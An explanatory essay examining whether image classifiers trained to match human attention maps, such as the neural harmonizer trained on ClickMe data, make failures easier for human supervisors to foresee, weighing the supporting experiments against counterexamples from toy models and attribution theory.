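# Whether human-like perception makes AI failures foreseeable: the argument and its limits

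## What it means for a model to see as people do, and for a failure to be foreseeable

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows. The best classifiers now match or beat people on standard tests, but they make some mistakes that no person would make, which makes them hard to supervise. Some vision researchers argue that if a classifier relied on the parts of an image that people rely on, it would fail where people expect it to. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* that more human-like models would resolve current networks' problems with predictability.

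Whether human-like perception makes AI failures foreseeable depends on what "seeing alike" and "expecting a failure" mean, and each phrase has several meanings. Almost all the evidence comes from programs that name objects in still photographs.

### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number ranges from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three such grids, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a usual input size for the networks discussed here, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

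A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple rule to them, such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each category the network can assign. A final step, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the network's answer is "cat".

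Training sets the network's weights. Most of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard training set holds about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. The training software runs a photograph through the network, compares the resulting probabilities with the correct label, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the correct label more probable. The label is the only guidance, and it doesn't specify that "dog" refers to the animal and not to the sofa underneath it. If sofas help to pick out dogs, the network will learn to use sofas as evidence of a dog.

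### Saliency gradients

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) offers a way to find out whether the sofa matters. It starts with a simple hypothetical case in which the score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w · I + b, where I is the image written as a long list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is the constant. The size of each weight would then measure how important that pixel is to the score.

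A deep network is far more complicated than that. Very close to any one image I₀, though, its score behaves almost like a weighted sum, and calculus supplies the weights:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I, taken at I₀.

This list w is the saliency gradient. For each number in the image, it gives how fast the score would change if that number changed. The procedure that adjusts weights during training can compute it in a single pass. To make a picture from it, Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept, for each pixel, the largest of its three gradient values, one per colour. Bright spots mark pixels where a tiny change would move the score a lot.

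A gradient of this kind describes only the effect of small changes to one particular image, and it may be a poor guide to what would happen if somebody covered the dog's head. Other methods of drawing a feature importance map (a picture of how much each part of an image matters to a decision) can give a different picture for the same network. So with any map, one must still ask whether it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the decision depended on, or only plausible, meaning that people find it convincing. The word "saliency" can also confuse newcomers, because vision scientists use it to mean how strongly a part of a scene catches the eye.

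### Asking people what matters, and watching where they look

To compare a network with people, researchers also need feature importance maps from people. They collect these human attention maps in two ways, and the results differ considerably.

One way to compare human and machine vision is to ask which parts of a picture identify the object. Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) studied this in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* with a two-player online game called Clicktionary. One player, the teacher, saw a whole image. The other, the student, saw a blank canvas and had to type the name of the object. As the teacher dragged the mouse over the image, small squares, 18 pixels wide on an image of 300 by 300, appeared on the student's canvas. Once the teacher started, squares kept appearing until the student answered correctly, and each had to touch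 the one before, so the teacher could not scatter them or draw hints with the trail. Teams scored higher when they used fewer squares. The researchers made a map for each image by averaging the number of squares at each pixel over all the pairs who played it. Players agreed closely. When the researchers randomly split the participants in their largest experiment into two halves, the halves' maps had a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of pixels from most to least important.

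Clicktionary paired up strangers, which was slow, and it yielded maps for only a few hundred images. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student with a neural network and called the new game ClickMe. The player saw an ImageNet photograph labeled with its category and painted the most informative parts, while the network tried to classify the photograph from the painted regions alone. A round ended when the network succeeded or after seven seconds. Over eight months in 2017, 1,235 participants produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images.

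That is enough data to train on, and Fel and colleagues use it in their neural harmonizer, a training method that penalises differences between a network's saliency gradients and human attention maps. But there are only about 2.4 maps per image, so the ClickMe map for any one image comes from very few people, and the average correlation between two players on the same image was 0.58 (against 0.18 for two players on different images). Players might also have learned to click whatever helped the network recognise the image instead of what matters to a human eye. Linsley and colleagues looked for signs of this in their 200 most frequent players and found none. The network recognised the image in 53.6 per cent of these players' rounds in both the first and second halves of their play.

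ClickMe maps nearly always centre on the face for animals, even snakes, and on wheels, cockpits and engines for vehicles. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that they differ from a plain outline of the object because players favour its front. The maps also record judgement, since players know the answer from the start and mark what seems to justify it. That may not be what their own visual systems used in the first fraction of a second.

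The other way to map human attention is to set no task and record where people look. Laboratories do this with eye trackers, which are expensive and limit each study to a modest number of images. *SALICON* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2015) built a larger dataset by recording the movements of a computer mouse instead. People were told to explore photographs freely. Each photograph was sharp only around the cursor and grew blurrier with distance from it, imitating the way human vision loses detail away from the centre of gaze. Sixty people viewed each of 10,000 images from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and the researchers pooled the cursor positions into one smooth map per image.

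SALICON maps, which researchers often describe as eye-fixation maps, use mouse movements as a stand-in for eye fixations. *Saliency Revisited* (Tavakoli, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) compared mouse and eye data on the same 700 images and found that the broad patterns agreed well. But people's eyes dwelt more on faces than on moving things, while the mouse data showed the reverse. Mouse data from 90 people also predicted where eyes would go less well than eye-tracking data from 15 people.

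The two sorts of human map differ considerably. On images that had both, Linsley and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 between Clicktionary and SALICON. In the later ClickMe study, 120 people had about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, with most of the picture hidden. Those who saw the regions that ClickMe players favour reached peak performance once 6 per cent of the pixels were visible, while those who saw the regions that SALICON favours needed the whole picture to reach it. The gap makes sense if one thinks of a snapshot of someone standing beside a refrigerator. An idle viewer will look at the face, but someone who has to show why the other thing is a refrigerator will point to the door handle.

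A claim that a model "attends like a human" needs to specify which human map the model's map matches and how the match is scored. Fel and colleagues divide the rank correlation between a model's map and the human one by the correlation among people's own maps, which is 0.66 in their ClickMe data. A model whose maps correlate with human maps at 0.33 would count as 50 per cent aligned.

### Looking, using and erring

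Matching maps are one kind of likeness to human vision, a likeness in where the observer looks. A network takes in every pixel at once, so "where it looks" can only mean which pixels its score depends on most.

Fel and colleagues warn that two observers can pick out the same regions of a picture and still use them differently to reach a decision. To try to measure this use directly, they showed people and networks pictures with between 1 and 100 per cent of the most important features visible, and plotted how accuracy rose as more appeared. If two curves rise together, the observers turn visible evidence into correct answers at the same rate. This captures only a limited part of how they decide, because the curves do not show whether an observer relied on the outline of an ear or the texture of its fur.

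A third way a model can resemble people is in its errors. Two observers who each get 90 of 100 images right may fail on the same ten or on ten different ones, and even when they fail on the same image, they may give it different wrong names. Error consistency is the overlap in their failures beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

Any of these can be present without the others. Two observers may both look at a dog's head, one judging by shape and the other by fur. Their maps will match, but they will classify a shaved poodle differently. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, built this separation into a training procedure by adjusting only the weights that govern how a network distributes its attention and freezing those thought to store its knowledge of features. Two observers may also gain accuracy at the same rate as more of a bird is revealed in a picture, even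 though one relies on the beak and the other on the wings when the whole bird is visible.

Observers can make the same errors without using the same method. A photograph may be so dark, or its label so plainly wrong, that every observer fails on it, whatever method each one uses. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) makes the general point about success, that a machine can match human performance while its inner workings remain very different. Conversely, observers who look at the same things and use them in the same way may still make different errors because they have learned different things. For example, ImageNet labels some photographs "border collie", but most people would say "dog", and many of them could not name the breed however carefully they looked.

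### Three grades of foresight

The meaning of "foreseeable" varies just as much. In the weakest sense, a failure is foreseeable if people know which kinds of input are risky. For example, the owner of a bird-identification app may know that it does badly at dusk, which is enough to decide when not to use it or to warn others about it.

A stronger grade of foreseeability is knowing whether the model will fail on a particular input. A supervisor who has to step in before a mistake does damage needs this. The skill is easy to overrate. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who always predicts "right" will be correct 90 per cent of the time without foreseeing a single failure, so a fair test has to measure more than raw accuracy.

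The most demanding grade is knowing which wrong answer the model will give. With 1,000 categories, a model can give 999 wrong answers, and some are worse than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for an advertisement is more dangerous than one that mistakes it for a give-way sign. Meeting this grade does not always mean meeting the weaker ones. Somebody may be sure that the app will say "raven" if it gets this crow wrong, but have no idea whether it will get the crow wrong.

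Whether a failure is foreseeable also depends on who is predicting it and what they know. An engineer with a long record of a model's past errors can predict a good deal about it even if it sees nothing like a person. According to the argument about human-like vision, people without such a record could predict failures too. They would look at a picture, ask themselves whether they would find it hard and what they might mistake it for, and expect the model to do the same. This works only if the model's errors resemble human errors, and matching maps are at most a reason to expect that they do.

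### Attacks, shortcuts and unfamiliar images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model makes an error, while people see no relevant difference. The perturbation budget, usually written as ε (epsilon), limits the size of the change. With a budget of 4/255 per pixel, a pixel value of 120 out of 255 can change to any value from 116 to 124, a difference that is very hard to see.

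Some arithmetic shows how such small changes can be enough. In the earlier example, the cat led the dog by one point. Suppose this lead is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in the image, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and that every weight is either +0.0005 or −0.0005. Changing one number from 0 to 1 then shifts the lead by only 0.0005 points. But an attacker can change all the numbers at once, moving each by 4/255 in the direction that reduces the cat's lead, which can be read from the signs of the gradient. Together these changes reduce the lead by 150,528 × 0.0005 × 4/255, or about 1.18 points, so the dog now scores higher. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over such small distances they can behave enough like them for the same attack to work. A person looking at the altered picture still sees a cat and no sign that anything is wrong.

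A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use, and it can cause errors without an attacker. For example, a classifier might learn to tell trams from buses using photographs in which every tram runs beneath overhead wires and no bus does. The wires alone are enough to label every training image correctly. If the classifier relies on them, it will mistake trolleybuses, which draw their power from similar wires, for trams when a city that has them starts using it. Its accuracy before then would have given no sign of the problem.

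An out-of-distribution image comes from conditions different from those of the training data. A network trained on daytime holiday photos receives one when somebody connects it to a doorbell camera on a wet night. Researchers imitate such conditions with special test sets. Knights, for example, used ImageNet-C, which adds fog, snow or the blockiness of heavy file compression to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a separate collection called ObjectNet. Images like these often reveal a shortcut, but a network can also fail on them without one, for example because rain has blurred everything it would otherwise have used. The householder can guess that the doorbell will make more mistakes on wet nights, but it is much harder to predict which visitor it will misidentify and what it will mistake her for.

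## The case that human-like strategies make failures foreseeable

People foresee one another's mistakes every day, mostly without effort. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give some of the reasons. People tend to err at the edge of what they know, and their errors cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they often admit when they don't know enough. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, such as counting surgical instruments in hospitals and rotating dealers in casinos.

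Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, don't fit this pattern, according to Schneier and Sanders. Their errors seem to fall at random across subjects, and they sound as confident when an answer is absurd as when it is correct. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for instance by penalising mistakes more heavily the less intelligible they are. They could also build new safeguards that suit machines, such as asking the same question several times in different words and combining the answers. The essay is an opinion piece with no measurements of how the models' errors cluster, and Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the models' oddities, such as sensitivity to the wording of a question, are quite human. But the essay does explain the advantage of human-like mistakes, which is that the checks people already have for human error could catch them.

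Fel and colleagues make a similar case for vision, but they intervene earlier. They want a network to use the visual evidence that people use, and they expect better behaviour to follow. They wrote in 2022 that more human-like models would "resolve the problems with predictability and interpretability" of deep networks and control their tendency to rely on shortcuts. They make this claim in one sentence of their introduction, and the works they cite on predictability all concern methods of explaining networks.

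Fel repeated the claim almost word for word in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, but also turned it into a hypothesis. Explanation maps had failed to help people predict a classifier's answers on ImageNet, and Fel considered two possible reasons. The maps show which parts of an image a model uses but not what it detects there, and the model's strategies might be too far from human reasoning for a map to make them clear. Several models can reach the same accuracy by different strategies, and Fel suggested that some of these strategies may be closer to people's and easier for people to predict. This is more cautious than the sentence from 2022. It offers human-likeness as a way to choose among equally accurate models, and as something that might help people use an explanation.

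### The steps of the argument

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures from a wildlife camera, and a warden checks its work. If the classifier recognises herons by the bill and the long neck, the warden can expect errors on pictures in which reeds cover the bird's head. If it recognises them by the water they usually stand in, it may fail on a heron in a dry field, even in full view and good light, and the warden will not know why.

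Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People know which features identify an object, and they can tell when those features are hidden, blurred or misleading.
2. A model whose feature importance map matches a human attention map relies on the features that people rely on. This is false if the map misreports what the decision depended on, or if a shortcut can influence the decision without showing up in the map.
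3. A model that relies on those features will fail when they are missing or misleading, and will seldom fail otherwise. If so, such models should make the same mistakes as people, cope with unfamiliar images in which the features are still visible, and withstand changes too slight for people to notice. Models trained to withstand such changes, whose maps also tend to look human, should categorise images as people do.
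4. Therefore people can foresee the model's failures by looking at its inputs. The direct test is to ask them to. It also matters whether a human-looking map leads them to accept answers that they should have rejected.

The first premise has the most support. Fel and colleagues cite almost a century of work showing that different people look at similar places when they search for an object. They also cite studies in which adding or removing a few pixels decided whether people could recognise an object. Such studies show that people agree on what matters in a picture, but they provide less evidence about whether people can judge how hard a picture is for somebody else.

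The argument needs the words "seldom fail otherwise" in the third premise. A classifier might depend on both the heron's bill and the water. It would then fail when reeds hide the bill, as the warden expects, but also in the dry field, where the warden doesn't expect it to fail. Sharing some features with people makes some of a model's failures foreseeable, but most of them will be foreseeable only if the model also ignores what people ignore.

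### How the neural harmonizer works

Fel and colleagues built the neural harmonizer to give networks both habits. Training software works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. The harmonizer adds a term to it:

loss = C + λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺ ‖ + λ₂ · Σⱼ θⱼ²

C is the usual category loss, g is the network's saliency gradient for the photograph, h is the human attention map from ClickMe, and the θⱼ are the network's weights. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

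The category loss, C, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The network in the earlier example gave "cat" about 67 per cent and "dog" about 24, so C is about 0.41 if the photograph shows a cat and about 1.41 if it shows a dog. The last term, common in ordinary training, discourages very large weights. The middle term is new, and the software computes it in stages.

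The method turns the network's saliency gradient and the map painted by people into image pyramids, written P. A pyramid is a stack of copies of a map, each blurrier and smaller than the one before. This helps because people paint imprecisely. For example, in a strip of four pixels, a player might mark the second, giving (0, 1, 0, 0), while the network's gradient peaks at the first, giving (1, 0, 0, 0). Compared pixel by pixel, the two do not overlap. Averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs turns both into (0.5, 0), so they match exactly. The real pyramid blurs with a bell-shaped filter instead, but the effect is similar. The coarse levels reward the network for relying on the right part of the animal even if it misses the exact pixels.

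The next step is standardisation, written z. Human maps and gradients measure different things, so comparing their raw values would be meaningless. For each map, the software subtracts the average value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. It then sets negative values to zero, as the raised plus sign indicates, which leaves only the pattern of the most important regions. A human map with the values 0, 0, 2 and 6 becomes 0, 0, 0 and 1.63, as does a gradient with the values 0, 0, 0.0002 and 0.0006.

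Finally, the software measures the distance between the two processed maps at each level of the pyramid, adds up the distances, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss. It must therefore calculate how each weight affects both the answer and the saliency gradient, so the method requires these derivatives to exist throughout the network.

ClickMe provides human maps for fewer than one in six of ImageNet's training images. Fel and colleagues trained on the category alone for the rest, so the method relies on what the model learns from the mapped images carrying over to the others.

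*Sparks of Explainability* adds a mathematical reason to hope that models with matching saliency maps will behave alike. Fel proves that if two models have the same saliency gradient at every possible image, their scores can differ only by a constant. The gradient is a slope, and two landscapes with the same slope at every point have the same shape, although one may sit higher.

The harmonizer falls far short of that condition. It compares maps on a limited set of photographs, partly at low resolution, and after discarding their scale and less important regions. The human map also records where players painted, which is not the gradient of any function. Even the constant can matter. Adding 2 to a network's "dog" score on every image would leave that score's gradient unchanged, but the network would now label a picture that had scored 2 for cat and 1 for dog as a dog. The theorem makes the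 approach reasonable to try, but experiments must determine whether it works.

### What the 2022 study found

Before training any networks, Fel and colleagues measured how human-like 84 existing ones were. Fifty were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, trained on ImageNet alone. Ten were vision transformers (ViTs), most of which cut the image into patches and let each patch draw information from all the others. Another 13 had been specially trained to withstand noise or attacks.

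None of the networks came close to matching people. The most aligned, a convolutional network called DenseNet121, reached 38 per cent alignment with the ClickMe maps, a raw correlation of about 0.25. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to be less aligned. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8 per cent, but its alignment was 22 per cent. That was no better than BagNet33, which got only 63 per cent of images right.

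As a very crude baseline, Fel and colleagues also averaged the ClickMe maps into one map and used it as the prediction for every image. The average map is brightest near the middle because photographers tend to put things there. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than this average map did.

On the separate Clicktionary maps, alignment also fell as accuracy rose. The decline persisted when the researchers shrank the ClickMe maps by factors of 4 and 16, so disagreement about fine detail alone cannot explain it. They said it was equally likely that the newest networks had become better than people at the task or that they were partly exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain errors.

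Models trained with the harmonizer did not follow this pattern. A ViT's alignment rose from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent and its accuracy rose by 4 per cent, with no change to its architecture. Two older convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, improved similarly, while a third, EfficientNetB0, became much more aligned but barely more accurate. Harmonized models also matched the Clicktionary maps better. This is a useful check because the models had not trained on those maps, which came from a different game and different photographs.

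The gain in accuracy matters to the argument because few people would accept a worse classifier to get a more human-like one, but it is the less secure of the two results. Fel and colleagues trained the harmonized networks with their own recipe and compared them with networks that others had trained. They confirmed that the recipe without the harmonizer gave ResNet50 and VGG16 their published accuracy. They describe no such check for the ViT, so some of its 4 per cent gain may come from the recipe.

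These figures are now out of date, but the trend has continued. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, examined hundreds of networks, of which 111 matched human accuracy on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels. The maps closest to people's came from an adversarially trained ResNet50, a network trained on images altered to fool it so that its answers stay stable. Its maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. Alignment dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one. Linsley and colleagues give examples of ViTs relying instead on features such as backgrounds and watermarks, and report that harmonization reduces this reliance.

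Their 2025 argument is more about whether networks are good models of biological vision than about whether anybody can foresee a network's errors. They also concede that the strategies found by the most accurate networks may be inscrutable but could be very valuable in fields such as biomedical image analysis, which matters for both questions. The cue that reveals disease in a tissue scan may be one that no pathologist has noticed, so a network trained to look where pathologists look might become easier to supervise but miss the disease.

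A network can also acquire human-like maps without seeing any human data. The adversarially trained ResNet50 is one example. *Sparks of Explainability* describes another, a network built so that its scores for two images can never differ by more than the distance between them. Its saliency gradients matched ClickMe maps better than a harmonized ResNet50's did. Fel welcomed this result because human maps are laborious to collect. But the result also means that a high alignment score alone is not enough to establish whether a network learned a human strategy or merely a smooth response to its inputs.

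Researchers still treat the score as evidence about a model's strategy. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) checks whether a classifier depends on shortcuts by using the 2022 method to score its agreement with ClickMe maps.

### From where to how

Harmonization would do little for a supervisor if it only rearranged the bright spots on a map. The best evidence that it does more comes from the experiment in which Fel and colleagues varied how much of an object's important features was visible.

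The researchers recruited 199 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them whether a picture contained an animal. The 200 photographs came from ten ImageNet categories, five of animals, such as border collies and great white sharks, and five of vehicles, such as school buses and airliners. The researchers removed the colour so that it could not reveal the answer. For each photograph, software started at the pixel that Clicktionary players had valued most. It then spread outwards, favouring other valued pixels, until it had uncovered a set share of the important region. Scrambled noise filled the rest of the picture.

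Each picture stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds, and participants had to answer within a time limit that Fel and colleagues give as 550 milliseconds in their main text and 650 in an appendix. Human vision begins with a fast sweep of signals from the eye to the higher visual areas, and later stages send signals back. Most image classifiers have only the one-way sweep, so the time limit was meant to make the comparison fair by getting people's answers before the returning signals contributed much.

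The researchers showed the networks the same pictures and counted an answer as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 categories was an animal. Hurried people make mistakes even on intact pictures, so the researchers scored every observer relative to its own performance on those. They then compared the shape of the accuracy curves rather than their height.

Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones again tended to be less human-like. The harmonized ViT was an exception. It was highly accurate and its curve was close to the human one, while the ordinary ViT used the same visible features less efficiently than people did. The harmonizer's loss doesn't include these curves, so training on where people look had apparently changed how the network reached its decisions.

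A further result seems to support this reading. Vision transformers have attention weights, which govern how much each patch draws on the others, and attention rollout combines these weights across layers into a map. The rollout maps of the ordinary ViT had a correlation of 0.393 with human maps, and those of the harmonized ViT 0.38, so harmonization barely changed how the network allocates attention. Fel and colleagues concluded that it alters how a ViT integrates visual information into a decision. The result also complicates this reading, because harmonization made the ViT far more human-like as measured by its gradients but not as measured by its attention weights.

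The curves also allow a simpler explanation. The experiment uncovered the regions that human players consider important, and the harmonizer had trained the network to depend on such regions. The network should therefore do well when only those regions are visible, even if it uses them differently from people. Uncovering regions that people consider unimportant would help separate the two explanations, because a network with a human strategy should do as badly on them as people do.

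BagNet33 is another reason for caution. It had the most human-like curve of all the ordinary networks, yet it works by adding up evidence from patches 33 pixels wide and ignores how they fit together. It would therefore find as much evidence of a dog in an image cut into pieces and shuffled as in the intact image. Evidently, a network can have a human-like curve without using a human-like method. The task was also coarse. A network that mistook a border collie for a panther was still marked correct, because both are animals.

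Fel and colleagues also checked whether networks with human-like maps tended to have human-like curves. Across the ordinary networks, alignment with ClickMe correlated at 0.51 with alignment on the speeded task. For Clicktionary, which supplied the regions used in the experiment, the correlation was 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance. Including the harmonized models raised the correlations to 0.68 and 0.53, but these models were few and had all received the same treatment. So for ordinary networks, knowing which parts of an image a network relies on gives only a rough idea of how it makes decisions.

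Nobody in the study tried to predict a network's answer. The participants and the networks classified the same pictures, and the researchers compared their averages. Similar averages might help a supervisor with the weakest kind of foresight, knowing that a picture showing little of the object is risky. They do not show that the harmonized ViT and a person fail on the same pictures, let alone that a person could predict which ones.

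*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, bears more directly on the thesis's hypothesis that human-like models are easier to understand. It separated the internal activity of six vision transformers into thousands of features, each responding to something specific, such as one part of a traffic light. Participants studied examples of what set off a feature, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, an ordinary ViT trained on labelled images scored 86, and four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80.

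Models that grouped things into the same broad categories as people do tended to have more understandable features, but agreement with people on fine perceptual detail was not associated with the same benefit. The study covered only six models, so testing another could change either pattern. Participants had to predict where a feature would respond, which is different from predicting whether the model's answer would be wrong. Colin and colleagues also found that people are poor judges of their own understanding. When participants in a companion task described the features in words and rated their confidence, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the model that had come last in the clicking task.

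## The case against inferring a model's behaviour from a human-like map

Suppose the map of the warden's classifier is bright on the heron's bill and dark on the water, and the warden infers that the classifier will fail only when something hides the bill. A sceptic can accept the map but reject the inference, because many different models could have the same map, and they would not all fail on the same pictures.

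### One region, two uses

Imagine images with only three pixels. The first two, x₁ and x₂, make up the object, and the third is background. A value of 0 is mid-grey, positive values are lighter and negative values are darker. Two models each compute a score from the object's pixels and answer "positive" if the score is above zero. Model A adds the two pixels, and model B subtracts one from the other.

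| Object pixels (x₁, x₂) | Model A: x₁ + x₂ | Model B: x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, positive | 1, positive |
| (−1, 0) | −1, negative | −1, negative |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.0, positive | −0.2, negative |

If the first two rows are the whole training set, both models classify it perfectly. Their maps are also identical and look sensible. A small change to either object pixel changes both scores by the same amount, and a change to the background has no effect, so the gradient sizes are (1, 1) on the object and 0 elsewhere. But A measures how light the object is overall, while B measures whether its first pixel is lighter than its second. They therefore give opposite answers on the third image, although the object is in full view and the background is unchanged.

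Keeping the gradient's sign distinguishes the two models. A's gradient on the object is (1, 1) and B's is (1, −1), so lightening the second pixel raises A's score and lowers B's. For models this simple, the signed gradient determines everything except a possible constant.

The sign can't be used in a comparison with people, though, because human maps have no sign. A ClickMe map records how often players painted each pixel. A player might paint a robin's breast because of its redness, its roundness or its position under the beak, and the map would be the same in each case. Serre Lab's *Training*, a guide to the harmonizer's code from the group that built it, lists one value per pixel for the human maps and three for the images, so the human maps cannot record colour either. The guide omits the body of the loss function, so it doesn't show whether the code discards the sign of the network's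 gradient.

The formula published by Fel and colleagues uses the plain gradient, sign included. If the code does the same, the three-pixel example can be worked through as follows. Players who paint the whole object produce the map (1, 1, 0). Standardising it and setting negative values to zero gives (0.71, 0.71, 0), and A's gradient gives the same result. B's gives (1.22, 0, 0), a distance of 0.88 from the human map, so the harmonizer would penalise B, which seems right. But it would penalise a third model, −x₁ − x₂, more heavily. This model detects dark objects and relies on both painted pixels and nothing else, as someone might who recognises a dog by its black nose. Its processed gradient is (0, 0, 1.41), a distance of 1.73 from the human map. Using the signed gradient amounts to reading a human mark as "lighter here raises the score", which no player was asked to say. If the code discards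 signs instead, all three models match the human map perfectly.

Another difficulty is that standardisation subtracts the map's average, which removes any sensitivity spread evenly over the whole picture. Suppose a greyscale photograph has 50,000 pixels, of which a bird covers 5,000, and a network's gradient is 0.010 at each of the bird's pixels and 0.002 at each of the others. After standardisation, its map is identical to that of a network with no sensitivity to the background. The alignment score is also the same, since it depends only on the ranking of pixels. But lightening the bird by 0.01 would raise the network's output score by 0.5 points, while lightening the background by the same amount would raise it by 0.9, because the background has nine times as many pixels, each with a fifth of the gradient.

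*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compares real networks using a different kind of map, their attention. Ponnock trained small vision transformers to copy a teacher network's attention weights while learning their visual features from scratch. These students copied the teacher's attention almost exactly, coming on average 97 times closer to it than students that started from the teacher's own weights. Yet three of them, which stopped training at different times, differed in accuracy by up to 5.6 percentage points, even though their attention patterns matched to within measurement noise.

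The copies also kept less of their accuracy on unfamiliar images, such as sketches, than the other students did, largely because training had stopped too soon. When Ponnock trained the networks fully, the gap fell below a threshold fixed in advance in two cases out of three. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that copying a map leaves a network fragile. It better supports the sceptic's narrower point, because the networks' behaviour kept changing while their attention stayed the same, and nobody could have inferred the change from the attention maps. However, the teacher was a network rather than a group of people, and attention weights differ from the gradients that the harmonizer matches.

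### Between the photographs

The signs are enough to decide the question for A and B because each is a weighted sum, which has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image, and training can constrain it only at the training images. Fel's theorem applies to models whose gradients agree everywhere, so it gives no guarantee for such a network.

A second toy example shows how much freedom that leaves. Let a single number x describe each image, and let the training images be at 1, 2 and 3, labelled positive, and −1, −2 and −3, labelled negative. A linear model gives the score x, and a wavy model gives x − 2 sin²(πx). The subtracted term is zero and flat at every whole number but reaches 2 halfway between them. The two models therefore have the same score and the same gradient, including its sign, at every training image. At x = 1.5, the linear model scores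 1.5 and the wavy one −0.5, so the wavy model fails on an image midway between two that it got right. A taller wave would make the failure worse without changing the score or gradient at any training image.

Harmonized networks are constrained at more points than the number of human maps suggests. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), a follow-up that harmonized six networks, describes how its training software randomly cropped and mirrored the photographs, and blended pairs of them, along with their maps. This extends the match to images similar to each photograph and to some of the images between them. But cropping or mirroring a photograph of a heron in a pond doesn't change the setting, so the method puts no direct constraint on the gradient for a heron in a dry field unless somebody has photographed one and somebody else has painted a map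 for it.

Two popular methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, take in more of the model's behaviour than its response to tiny changes. They compare the image with a baseline, such as an all-black picture, and divide the difference in score among the pixels. Both are *complete*, which means that the shares add up to exactly that difference. They are also *linear*, which means that if a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's share depends only on its own function.

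*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods with these two properties can be less reliable than the plain gradient. A moderately rich class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains pairs that have the same map but behave completely differently near the image. So no rule for reading such a map can guarantee better-than-random predictions of what the model would do if a feature changed.

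A feature's positive share of the score doesn't show that increasing the feature would raise the score. For example, suppose two models each have a single feature x, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the image, and their scores are x and 4x − 3x². Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, so any complete method must give the feature a share of 1 in both models. But increasing x to 1.2 raises the first score to 1.2 and lowers the second to 0.48. The plain gradient gets the direction right in both cases, because at the image it is 1 for the first model and −2 for the second.

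The theorem doesn't apply to the harmonizer, which uses the plain gradient, but it lowers the chance that replacing the gradient with one of these methods would justify the inference from map to behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that anyone with a specific question about a model try to answer it by running the model many times on suitably altered inputs. For example, the warden could paste the heron into a picture of a dry field and see how the model responds.

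### Foreseeing a person's mistakes

Even if someone overcame all of these problems and built a classifier that errs exactly as a competent colleague would, the warden would still have to predict the colleague's errors. Someone who spots a half-hidden heron at once may find it hard to believe that anybody could miss it. The regularities in human error that Schneier and Sanders describe help to predict when a person will be unreliable, but they are less help in predicting which photograph the person will get wrong.

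ClickMe players do not fully agree even about which parts of a picture matter. This is only indirect evidence about how well people can foresee each other's errors, because what people consider important is different from what they get wrong. But however well the players agree, if the warden can foresee 40 per cent of a colleague's errors, making a classifier behave just like that colleague will not, by itself, let the warden foresee more than 40 per cent of the classifier's errors.

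Human-like perception might even make supervision less useful. Suppose a person and a classifier each get 90 of 100 pictures right. If they fail on the same ten, the person will agree with the classifier's wrong answers and correct none of them. If they have only one failure in common, a person who knew when to trust the classifier could reduce the errors from ten to one. Supervision therefore works best when the model's errors are easy to foresee but different from the supervisor's own, and a model that sees exactly as people do can't meet both conditions.

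### Better measures, or a different target

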